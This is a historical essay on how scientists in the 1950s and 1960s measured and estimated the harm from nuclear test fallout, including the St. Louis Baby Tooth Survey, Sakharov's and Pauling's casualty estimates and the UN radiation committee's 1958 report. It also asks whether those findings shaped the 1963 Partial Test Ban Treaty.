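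Bone gives the most direct evidence, but scientists had to take it from the dead, and few of the dead were children. In the mid-1950s, American government scientists tried teeth instead, but had too few samples to be sure that teeth matched bone. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that countries collect children's milk teeth on a large scale. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, began doing so that December. According to Washington University's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, many of the committee's members opposed nuclear testing, but the committee never took an official position. The US Public Health Service paid for the university's laboratory with a $197,454 grant.

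Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and families sent in each tooth with details of the child's background. In the spring of 1960, they collected 10,000 teeth in one month, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the collection, reported on 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) found that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions took up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could stand in for bone.

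The strontium in a tooth can also be dated, because the crown keeps what it took up while forming. About a third of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth, but almost all of a second molar's forms afterwards. The university's laboratory collected teeth from bottle-fed children, pooled them by type and year of birth, and compared them with local milk. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, the biochemist Harold Rosenthal reported that strontium-90 in incisors was about 0.63 times the level in milk, whether fallout was rising or falling.

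| Birth year | Place | Strontium-90 in baby incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–54 | St. Louis | 0.45 |
| 1956 | St. Louis | 2.19 |
| 1957 | St. Louis | 2.79 |
| 1957 | Toronto | 1.96 |
| 1957 | California | 1.53 |
| 1957 | East Texas and New Orleans | 3.43 |
| 1958 | St. Louis | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | St. Louis | 10.6 |

Rosenthal also found that German baby teeth from 1952–54 matched those from St. Louis, and that two Japanese samples from 1956 were close to Californian ones. These comparisons are better evidence of agreement than the large increases people often quote, which depend heavily on the first year chosen because the starting level was close to zero. Washington University reports a hundredfold rise between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965. History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of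 Nuclear Testing* reports a fiftyfold rise from 1951 to 1963. From Rosenthal's 1952–54 average to his peak, the rise is about 24-fold.

Children don't lose their incisors until about age six or seven. The teeth that Reiss analysed therefore came mostly from children born in the early 1950s, before the largest tests, and the peak in the table can't have been known until around 1970. When the superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, milk measurements were much more current. In June of that year, strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached 38 picocuries per gram of calcium, the highest monthly average of the period.

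The survey measured how much strontium-90 children absorbed but did not track whether they later became ill. As late as the early 1970s, Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown.

### Negligible risk or thousands of deaths

Scientists knew that large doses of radiation caused cancer and genetic damage. They had studied survivors of the atomic bombs, radiologists and irradiated mice, but almost all of these subjects had received much larger doses than people got from fallout. To estimate the harm from fallout, scientists had to extrapolate to lower doses, at which nobody had seen any effect.

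Under the linear no-threshold assumption, harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. The best argument for it came from genetics, since a single ionisation (the knocking of an electron off an atom) can permanently alter a gene. The rival idea was that doses below some threshold are safe, perhaps because cells can repair small amounts of damage. Its supporters could point to the absence of visible harm at low doses, though even thousands of extra cases could pass unnoticed among the many millions of people who fall ill for other reasons.

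The American and British expert reports of 1956 were reassuring about genetic damage, even though the experts in both countries accepted that it had no safe threshold. The British experts reasoned that a dose large enough to double the mutation rate in a small group of prospective parents would have no noticeable effect on that group, and that the damage became appreciable only when counted over a whole population. On strontium-90, the Americans saw no reason to object if everyone carried a tenth of the amount permitted for radiation workers, whereas the British wanted governments to reconsider if levels in bone rose much above a hundredth of the workers' limit.

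Andrei Sakharov, who was then designing hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, showed what happens when a very small risk is multiplied by a very large population. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the harm from the carbon-14 that one megaton of nuclear explosions produces:

cases = dose per person × number of people × cases per unit of dose

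Sakharov based his dose estimate on the carbon-14 that already exists in nature. Cosmic rays make it at a known rate, and it settles at a known level in all living things. The ratio of that level to that rate gave him the number of decays each new atom would eventually cause in a gram of living carbon, without tracing the atom through air, forests and sea. A megaton releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, nearly all of which make carbon-14. The resulting dose was 0.00075 roentgens, a unit Sakharov treated as equal to a rad. The dose would be spread over some 8,000 years, so nobody would receive all of it.

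For the risk, he assumed that 2 percent of births involve a hereditary disease and that natural radiation, at 10 roentgens over a 60-year life, causes 5 percent of those diseases. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.0001 cases per roentgen. He tripled the figure to include cancer and other effects, and assumed a future world population of 30 billion:

0.00075 × 30,000,000,000 × 0.0003 = 6,750

Sakharov estimated, with some rounding, that carbon-14 from nuclear tests would eventually harm 6,600 people per megaton. He put the tests up to then at 50 megatons, which gave about 330,000 victims. Including strontium and caesium raised his estimate to 500,000.

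The same estimate can also be presented as a tiny risk. Spread over 8,000 years, 330,000 cases come to about 40 a year among 30 billion people, so someone who lives for 60 years would have about a 1 in 12 million chance of being one of them. An official could truthfully call that negligible, while a campaigner could truthfully say that the tests had condemned hundreds of thousands of people. The same measurements are also compatible with there being no victims, which would be true if there is a safe threshold above these doses.

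Sakharov rejected two common defences of testing. One was that cosmic rays give people a larger dose than fallout does. He answered that the tests added victims to those whom natural radiation already harmed, and that the two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's deaths, which did not make war normal. The other compared fallout with car accidents. He replied that cars raise living standards and that the law can hold a careless driver responsible, whereas nobody could ever prove that a test had caused a particular death, and future generations could not defend themselves.

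### Pauling against Teller

The American chemist Linus Pauling made a very similar calculation a few months after Sakharov. He estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects (von Hippel, 2022, *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*). That is about 1,800 per megaton, compared with Sakharov's estimate of 2,200 hereditary cases per megaton. Pauling is unlikely to have copied Sakharov, who was unknown outside the Soviet weapons programme and whose paper received no public notice in the West.

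The agreement between Sakharov and Pauling is less impressive than it looks, partly because their results were not fully independent. Sakharov relied partly on American work, including that of the geneticist Hermann Muller and a book on radiocarbon dating by Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner who defended testing. Pauling used a speech by Libby. Pauling also counted 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns, for which Sakharov had no corresponding figure.

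According to EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*, Libby had dismissed the carbon-14 from tests as insignificant compared with the natural amount. His comparison was reasonable, since all the atmospheric tests up to 1980 raised the world's carbon-14 by only about 2 percent. Pauling concluded from the same figures that there would be many victims, and he gave the United Nations a petition to end testing from more than 11,000 scientists.

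Pauling's best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, who debated him on Californian television in February 1958. Teller wrote in *Life* magazine that radiation from tests "need not necessarily be harmful" and might even be helpful. He argued that further testing would lead to "clean" bombs, which would get almost all their energy from fusion and produce hardly any fission products. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii had objected in December 1957 that such bombs would still release neutrons, which would make carbon-14. Sakharov calculated that fusion and fission weapons released nearly the same number of neutrons for a given yield. The Soviet critics had the better argument here, because a clean bomb would reduce strontium-90 but not carbon-14.

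The dispute over small doses was harder to resolve. Von Hippel multiplied modern UN dose estimates by the cancer risks in a 2006 report from the US National Academies, and got 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses from the carbon-14 of all atmospheric tests. Scaled up to the same number of megatons, Sakharov's estimate is 3 million. The totals agree partly because Sakharov assumed a larger future population than the UN now does and a lower risk of cancer, and these two errors offset each other. According to the Academies' report, nobody had demonstrated genetic harm among the Japanese survivors. Von Hippel's estimate still rests on the linear no-threshold assumption, so it can't confirm that assumption.

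Sakharov's views were closer to Pauling's than either man's were to Teller's, so these scientists did not divide neatly into East and West. But Sakharov's paper was also useful to the Soviet state. It appeared in an official journal, attacked "propagandistic" claims for the clean bomb, and called for an end to tests while Moscow was campaigning to end them. Sakharov meant what he wrote, but his paper can't show what Soviet scientists would have been free to publish if their government had wanted to defend testing.

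### The United Nations committee

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) on 3 December 1955 to collect and assess information on radiation and its effects. Fifteen countries appointed scientists to it: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt (united with Syria as the United Arab Republic by 1958), France, India, Japan, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States. According to UN documents, the Assembly asked in November 1957 for a report as early as possible. The committee delivered it on 13 June 1958, and the UN distributed it on 10 August.

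Soviet and American scientists agreed on a good deal in that report. They concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage, and perhaps illness in the people exposed. They also agreed that fallout affected the whole world and that the damage might become appreciable before anyone could identify its cause. They acknowledged how little they knew, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* quoted the committee as saying that its estimates might be too low or too high.

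The Soviet members wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to test explosions. India proposed a narrower statement that tests were currently the main source of rising contamination. The committee voted down both drafts and recorded the votes in footnotes.

| Vote | Soviet draft: stop tests immediately | Indian draft: tests are the main source of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| For | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States |
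| Against | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United States | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden |
| Abstained | Belgium, India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

The Soviet draft failed by ten votes to three, with only Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic joining the Soviet Union in favour. The Indian draft failed on a tie, with the United States in favour, Britain against and the Soviet Union abstaining. So the members split into recognisable blocs over what governments should do, but not over where contamination came from.

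A Belgian draft provided the compromise. The committee concluded that every step to reduce people's exposure to radiation would benefit health. Its examples were avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial radiation and ending contamination by nuclear explosions. It said that controlling these sources involved decisions outside its scope. The Soviet members got a statement that ending tests would be good for health, without the direct call to end them that the Western members had avoided.

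American officials did not regard the compromise as a victory. In May 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, sent Washington a secret assessment of the draft report (State Department, *Telegram 1310 From USUN*). He expected people to read the conclusion as a call to suspend testing on medical grounds. He did not claim that the Soviets had distorted the science, and he noted that few of the facts were entirely new and that many came from the American academy's own report. Because he was giving private advice, he had no obvious reason to hide any doubts about the evidence.

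Lodge listed the figures that worried him most. On the draft's most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects. People who lived on rice might receive five times as much radiation to their bone marrow as milk drinkers. The highest leukaemia figure is about one case a year for every 100,000 people then alive, so each government could again describe it as either a small risk or a large number of victims. Lodge doubted that stressing the uncertainty would help Washington, because others would reply that it was better to err on the side of safety.

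UNSCEAR's second comprehensive report, published in 1962 after both superpowers had resumed atmospheric testing, went further than the first. It stated that nothing could effectively prevent the harm from worldwide contamination, and that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations. This was much closer to what the Soviet members had wanted in 1958, although the Soviet Union was itself testing when the report came out. The committee's members had moved closer on policy, but they still had not settled whether very small doses cause cancer or agreed on the number of victims.

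### National differences and secrets

Higuchi, drawing on English, Russian and Japanese sources, examines how scientific communities came to differ in the 1950s over what they could claim to know about fallout. In Japan the subject began with the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* and with contaminated fish. Governments could not keep a monopoly on fallout measurements. Japanese chemists analysed ash from the boat and found uranium-237, which helped physicists abroad work out that much of the bomb's energy had come from fission of its uranium casing, a detail Washington was keeping secret. In 1955 the British *Atomic Scientists' Journal* printed articles on the tests' effects in Japan and on radioactive ash over Calcutta.

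Britain's experts outside government still had close ties to the state. Laucht (2015), in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*, describes the Atomic Scientists' Association, the main organisation of British nuclear scientists, as torn between speaking out and remaining "objective" about politics. Several members had worked for the government. When the association prepared a statement on strontium hazards in April 1957, it wrote to the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Health and the prime minister's office just before newspapers reported the statement. In the United States, the agency that built the bombs also funded much of the research on fallout. Soviet geneticists had to contend with state-backed Lysenkoism. In all three countries, scientists' relations with the state affected what they said in public, though in different ways.

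Governments were most secretive about the weapons themselves and about contamination near their own sites. The Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955, almost a year after the Castle Bravo test, to publish *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. The total yield of the tests was also hard to establish. Sakharov assumed 50 megatons and Pauling 30, but by the end of 1957 the real figure was about 95. At Sakharov's rate of 10,000 victims per megaton, the correct yield would have almost doubled his total to 950,000.

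The Soviet Union also hid the Kyshtym accident of 1957, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant and contaminated part of the Urals. Moscow did not publicly admit it until 1989. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from the nearby city of Ozyorsk, includes a tooth from someone who had moved there from the contaminated area. The tooth's crown formed between 1955 and 1959. In 2009 its enamel contained about 2.1 becquerels (decays per second) per gram from strontium-90 and the yttrium it decays into, several times the highest St. Louis average even after half a century of decay. One tooth can't represent a region, but this one shows how much worse local contamination could be than the worldwide levels UNSCEAR was discussing.

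UNSCEAR's information also had gaps for other reasons. According to United Nations (1958) minutes, a delegate told a General Assembly committee in December 1958 that the scientists had lacked data from a large part of the world through no fault of their own. Mainland China, for example, had no seat at the UN.

### How much the rivals shared by 1963

The two sides had shared evidence that contamination was worldwide and that small doses were possibly harmful, in the strict sense that each knew the other accepted it. Their representatives had approved the same text, and Lodge's telegram shows that American officials took it seriously in private. They had less shared evidence about the number of victims, because the committee's range was wide enough to support both alarm and reassurance. The governments did not share what they knew about weapon designs and the worst contamination at home.

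Much of the evidence both sides used also came from the United States. Soviet scientists could check it by measuring radioactivity in their own milk and rain, and any serious discrepancy would have been excellent propaganda for them. This makes the measurements more trustworthy than the estimates of harm, for which Sakharov and others used Western genetics and radiation data.

Internal Soviet records would settle many of the remaining questions. The Soviet delegation's instructions for the 1958 meetings would show whether its scientists reached their position on testing themselves or received it from Moscow. Comparing Soviet monitoring data with what the government gave UNSCEAR would show whether it left out high readings. The committee's working drafts would show which sentences the Soviet and American members changed, and whether they were arguing about the evidence or about how the public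 would interpret it. If private Soviet estimates matched the published ones, the agreement was probably genuine. If Soviet officials privately thought the harm was trivial, the delegation's call to end tests was propaganda, whatever Sakharov believed.

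## Whether fallout findings shaped the Partial Test Ban Treaty

Public fear of fallout made testing politically difficult, and without that fear the superpowers might never have negotiated a treaty on testing. But the fear does less to explain why they signed one in 1963. Between 1959 and 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected a ban on atmospheric tests three times, although scientists in both countries already agreed that fallout was worldwide and possibly harmful. In July 1963 he proposed such a ban himself.

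### From Castle Bravo to the Geneva experts

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 made fallout a diplomatic problem. About a month later, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing. One of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew died that September. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 mostly declassified American documents with commentary, concludes that radiation played a role in his death.

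In May 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Soviets on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said. He was talking about America's reputation, not radiation. That month, military analysts who took radiation seriously as a weapon reported that a 15-megaton explosion could contaminate about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life.

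Public concern grew over the next five years. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes radioactive rain falling on Chicago in 1955 and a "full-blown fallout scare" by 1959, when strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, campaigned for a test ban. In 1957 peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which became the most important American group opposed to testing.

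By the late 1950s, according to History News Network, most Americans told pollsters that fallout was a "real danger". In late 1959, 77 percent wanted to continue the moratorium on testing then in force. But in July 1961 a Gallup poll cited by the JFK Library found the public two to one in favour of testing. The questions in the two polls may have been rather different, since someone could support a halt that both sides observed and still want to test if the other side might be cheating. Still, no finding in the meantime had shown that fallout was safe, while relations with Moscow had worsened over Berlin. Boyer notes that opposition to testing generally fell when those relations got worse.

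On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told the Chinese premier that every test harmed people's health and threatened future generations, citing as evidence a petition to the United Nations from 9,235 academics. He also argued that a ban would be easier to agree while only three countries had the bomb. The letter was a formal appeal for support, so it is poor evidence of what worried him in private. But the second argument was awkward to put to Zhou, because China had started work on its own bomb. State Department analysts had suggested a week earlier that Moscow probably saw a ban as a "relatively cheap way" to stop a fourth country from getting one.

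The Americans suspected that the Soviet renunciation of nuclear testing was a stunt. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower called it "peculiar" that the announcement came just after the Soviets had finished a test series of unprecedented intensity. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he privately liked the idea of responding with a high-level UN conference on a ban because it might "make Khrushchev squirm".

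Eisenhower also had more serious reasons, neither of which depended on fallout. He told Lewis Strauss, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the commission's policy of continued testing offered nothing but an endless arms race. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had also advised him that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958, so a ban would preserve an American lead.

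In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They considered air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries hurried through some last tests and then stopped.

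The UN radiation committee had published its report twelve days before Eisenhower's offer. Of the two joint reports, the one about detection had the more visible effect on policy. That supports the contacts view, since the Geneva scientists gave their governments something practical. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought nobody had discussed disarmament controls so seriously before the talks.

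### The deadlock over inspection

Formal negotiations began in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and soon ran into trouble over how to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union wanted a veto over the visits.

In January 1959 the Americans announced that data from their latest underground tests, Hardtack II, showed that detecting such tests was much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called the new figures a diversion and refused to discuss them. The figures were wrong. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union, and that secrecy hid the mistake for several years. In July 1959, relying on the faulty numbers, Eisenhower's advisers told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year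 equivalent to half a kiloton or more. He concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

The Soviet side was not always candid either. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, reported in December 1959 that Soviet scientists had privately accepted the American claim that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. They denied it in the public sessions. The two delegations of scientists therefore agreed on some of the physics, but their governments could not use the agreement.

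The dispute narrowed to the number of inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand from 20 to between 8 and 10, and in early 1963 President John F. Kennedy authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviets offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

A rough calculation shows what these numbers meant. The Americans had arrived at 20 by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors pick tremors at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one, then

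chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − inspections ÷ 100)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of secret tests in a year. For ten secret tests:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of ten secret tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 89% |

The gap between three inspections and five was modest, and it must have mattered less once American research in 1962 showed that there were fewer tremors that could be confused with tests than the negotiators had assumed. Intelligence about where to look would also have raised every figure in the table. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the treaty left out underground tests because Moscow would not accept up to five inspections a year. This is true but incomplete, since the number was probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev disliked having any inspectors, and later wrote in his memoirs that they would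 have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His fear of spying was more than an excuse, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country.

### Why the treaty's scope fits both explanations

Either fear of fallout or the limits of verification would explain why the treaty bans tests in the air but permits them underground. Both explanations depend on where the debris goes. Debris from an explosion in the air drifts across borders, where people swallow it and foreign aircraft can collect samples of it. The rock around an underground explosion traps the debris, which protects the public but also hides the best evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

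The treaty's less prominent provisions don't do much to show whether fallout findings shaped it either. The treaty bans explosions far out in space, though these would have put little fallout on the ground and were hard to detect in 1963. The rule against underground tests that spread debris abroad looks like a health measure, and the treaty commits its signatories to work towards ending radioactive contamination. But neighbouring countries can also detect debris that crosses their borders, so the rule may reflect what could be verified.

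### Six offers in four years

The order in which the two sides made and refused offers is better evidence.

| Date | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Eisenhower: ban atmospheric tests up to 50 km now, the rest later | Khrushchev insists on a complete ban |
| February 1960 | United States: ban all tests except smaller underground ones | Soviets accept if the smaller tests also stop for a time; the planned summit collapses after they shoot down an American U-2 spy plane |
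| 3 September 1961 | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan: ban atmospheric tests, with no international inspection | Khrushchev rejects it on 9 September |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the air, in space and under water, and suspend underground ones indefinitely, without inspection | United States and Britain reject it |
| 27 August 1962 | United States and Britain: a complete ban or, failing that, one on tests in the air, in space and under water | Soviets reject both |
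| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev: ban tests in the air, in space and under water, and sign a non-aggression pact | Western governments accept the ban and put off the pact |

Eisenhower (1959) gave two reasons for the first of these offers in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*. He wrote that an atmospheric ban would not need the automatic on-site inspection that had held up the talks, and that it would calm fears of more radioactivity. He called the atmospheric phase "the most important" part of a complete ban.

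The Eisenhower administration's private papers from the same weeks emphasize inspection more. In *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*, Herter, then acting secretary of state, reminded the president that he had already approved the atmospheric ban "as a fallback position". In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 8816 to London*, Eisenhower told Macmillan that he wanted to give the talks "a note of hope" by banning the tests that agreed controls could monitor.

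John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, wanted to keep testing and had been pressing for a similar plan since January. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, turned him down because the Soviets could break off the talks and leave Washington with all the blame. So a leading advocate of the atmospheric ban inside the American government saw it as a way to save the weapons programme. He stood to gain from giving up atmospheric tests only because the public objected mainly to fallout. This fits Higuchi's argument that opponents of arms control helped bring about the atmospheric ban once they knew how to contain fallout underground.

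Khrushchev refused on 23 April. Eisenhower (1959) repeated the offer in May in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, again without success. The offer should have tempted a leader whose main worry was fallout, but the refusal doesn't prove that Khrushchev was indifferent to it. The moratorium was already keeping fallout out of the air, and the plan would still have required control posts and would have freed the Americans to test underground.

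The Soviet refusal of September 1961 is harder to excuse. Kennedy and Macmillan had dropped their demand for international inspection, so each country would monitor the others with its own instruments. The Soviet Union had just begun a new series of atmospheric tests, in which it exploded 31 devices in three months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

Kennedy was more reluctant to resume testing, but he did so too. He began with underground tests on 15 September 1961 and waited until the following April to test in the atmosphere. Fallout affected how he tested. The plan the AEC sent him in October 1961 limited the fission yield to reduce contamination. He also worried that people would photograph the mushroom cloud from a Nevada test, and he wanted that test at the end of the series. The United States and the Soviet Union still tested more than 200 weapons between them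 in 1961 and 1962.

### Kennedy's reasons

Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956. In the documents Burr and Montford selected, the reason he and his advisers gave most often was the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy to Moscow, to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

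In July 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, gave Kennedy a military argument for a test ban. He advised that a complete ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead, and that an atmospheric ban would let the country keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff questioned an atmospheric ban on 9 July 1963, Kennedy cut him off, saying that such a ban was to America's advantage.

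An atmospheric ban was a poor way to stop proliferation, because a new nuclear power could develop weapons underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised this but thought the ban "worth a try" anyway. At the end of June 1963, the agreed American and British position was still to seek a complete ban first, and an atmospheric ban only if that failed. We would expect this if verification, rather than fallout, determined the treaty's scope.

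Kennedy gave fallout much more prominence when he spoke to the public. In his television address of 26 July 1963, he listed it second among four reasons for the treaty, after reducing tension and before preventing proliferation and limiting the arms race. He spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". He conceded that their number might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards, but said that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. Sakharov had answered the same objection in much the same way five years earlier.

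Kennedy was trying to win support for the treaty in the Senate, so the address doesn't show how much fallout had influenced him. There is some evidence that it troubled him personally. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later recalled that when he told Kennedy rain brings fallout down, Kennedy asked whether it was in the rain outside the window. But Wiesner admired Kennedy, was speaking after his death, and had wanted a test ban himself. The safer conclusion is that Kennedy knew voters cared about fallout. American officials had been saying since 1954 that people abroad cared about it too. In 1958 Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

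Fallout may be absent from so many private discussions partly because of the documents Burr and Montford chose. They were illustrating diplomacy and verification, and a collection drawn from health officials' files would look different. Still, if radiation doses had driven the decision, they ought to have come up more often when the president's senior advisers met to settle the American position.

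### Khrushchev's reasons

Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 almost exactly what he had rejected in August 1962. Scientists learned little in those eleven months that could have changed his estimate of the harm from fallout, but much else had changed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Talks on inspection had failed again in January 1963, when the Americans asked for eight to ten visits and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev considered the best by any president since Roosevelt. According to ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories, the opening for a three-power meeting came in July, when Khrushchev signaled that he would leave underground tests out of the treaty.

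Soviet relations with China had also collapsed. Soviet and Chinese delegations were quarrelling in Moscow in the same weeks as the test-ban talks, and Beijing saw the treaty as directed against it. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only nation refusing to cooperate on a "highly emotional subject". At a Polish embassy reception, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would make it possible to "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested a bomb.

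This motive depended on fallout even though it was not about health. China would lose face by refusing the treaty only if people around the world wanted atmospheric tests to stop. When Khrushchev met Harriman and the British negotiator on 15 July, he said that a ban covering the air, space and water satisfied world opinion. He also opposed any wording that permitted peaceful nuclear explosions, because people around the world wouldn't understand it. His interests can't be fully separated from the public's fear of fallout.

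Germany also mattered. The United States was proposing a nuclear fleet that its European allies would help run, and Moscow feared that this would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. According to the State Department's notes to Kennedy's April 1963 *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Khrushchev used his reply to argue against placing nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO countries and left the test ban for another letter. In a briefing of 30 July 1963, the CIA listed his likely motives for agreeing to the ban as preventing proliferation, putting pressure on China, and easing tension in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. These were an outsider's guesses, but each fits something that Soviet officials said.

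However, according to sakharov.space, an admiring site about Andrei Sakharov's life, the breakthrough on the treaty came only after he convinced Khrushchev that the most dangerous tests could be banned on their own. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* also credits Sakharov with persuading the Soviet leadership, and connects his efforts to his estimates of radiation harm. If these accounts are right, this would be the clearest case in either country of a scientist bringing a fallout finding to a leader who trusted him.

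There is some evidence that fallout findings shaped the treaty. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii recalls that he and his fellow bomb designers at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 worried about the medical dangers of fallout and tried to get the government to accept a ban on all but underground tests. But their effort alone doesn't show that they changed the government's position, and the proposal was not new. Eisenhower had made a version of it in 1959, and Moscow had proposed something close to it in November 1961.

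Sakharov had also tried and failed to stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1958. In a passage from his memoirs reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he says he feared that new tests would delay a ban for years and cause hundreds of thousands or even millions of casualties. He proposed that the country wait at least a year, redesign its new weapons so that it could deploy them untested, and spend more on computers and models. The government resumed testing that autumn anyway. Since the leadership had access to his estimates in 1958, the estimates alone can't explain why it signed the treaty in 1963. He and his colleagues may also have helped by assuring the leadership, as the people who built the weapons, that the country could manage with underground tests.

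### The price of Senate approval

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and Kennedy's advisers believed that open opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would prevent ratification. In April 1963 the Chiefs still insisted that only testing "in all environments" could keep America ahead. In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's aides, later said this was a lot to concede. The readiness programme alone cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars before Congress ended it in 1993.

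Edward Teller and the Republican right attacked the treaty as a threat to security. The administration had insisted on a withdrawal clause because it didn't expect the Senate to approve a treaty without one. On 24 September the Senate voted 80 to 19 in favour, 14 votes more than necessary. Burr and Montford credit both White House lobbying and years of campaigning by antinuclear activists, which had made the treaty popular. Concern about fallout therefore helped win public support, but it did not resolve the objections of the Chiefs, who sought and received more testing in return for their support.

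### What changed after 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 434 atmospheric tests before the treaty and none after it. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980. France conducted about 50, most of them after 1963. The treaty did not stop either country from testing, though some American officials had hoped it might.

History News Network reports that the average strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in the four years after the ban. Strontium-90 loses only about 9 percent of its radioactivity in four years, so most of the decline must have come from less new fallout reaching the pastures. The superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere at the end of 1962, before the treaty. The treaty made that halt permanent, whereas the previous pause had lasted less than three years and ended in the heaviest testing of the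 Cold War.

Testing continued after the treaty. According to Boyer, the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, because the moratorium covered almost three of the earlier years, but the treaty plainly did not slow the weapons programmes. The two superpowers exploded more than a thousand devices underground before they stopped in the early 1990s. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

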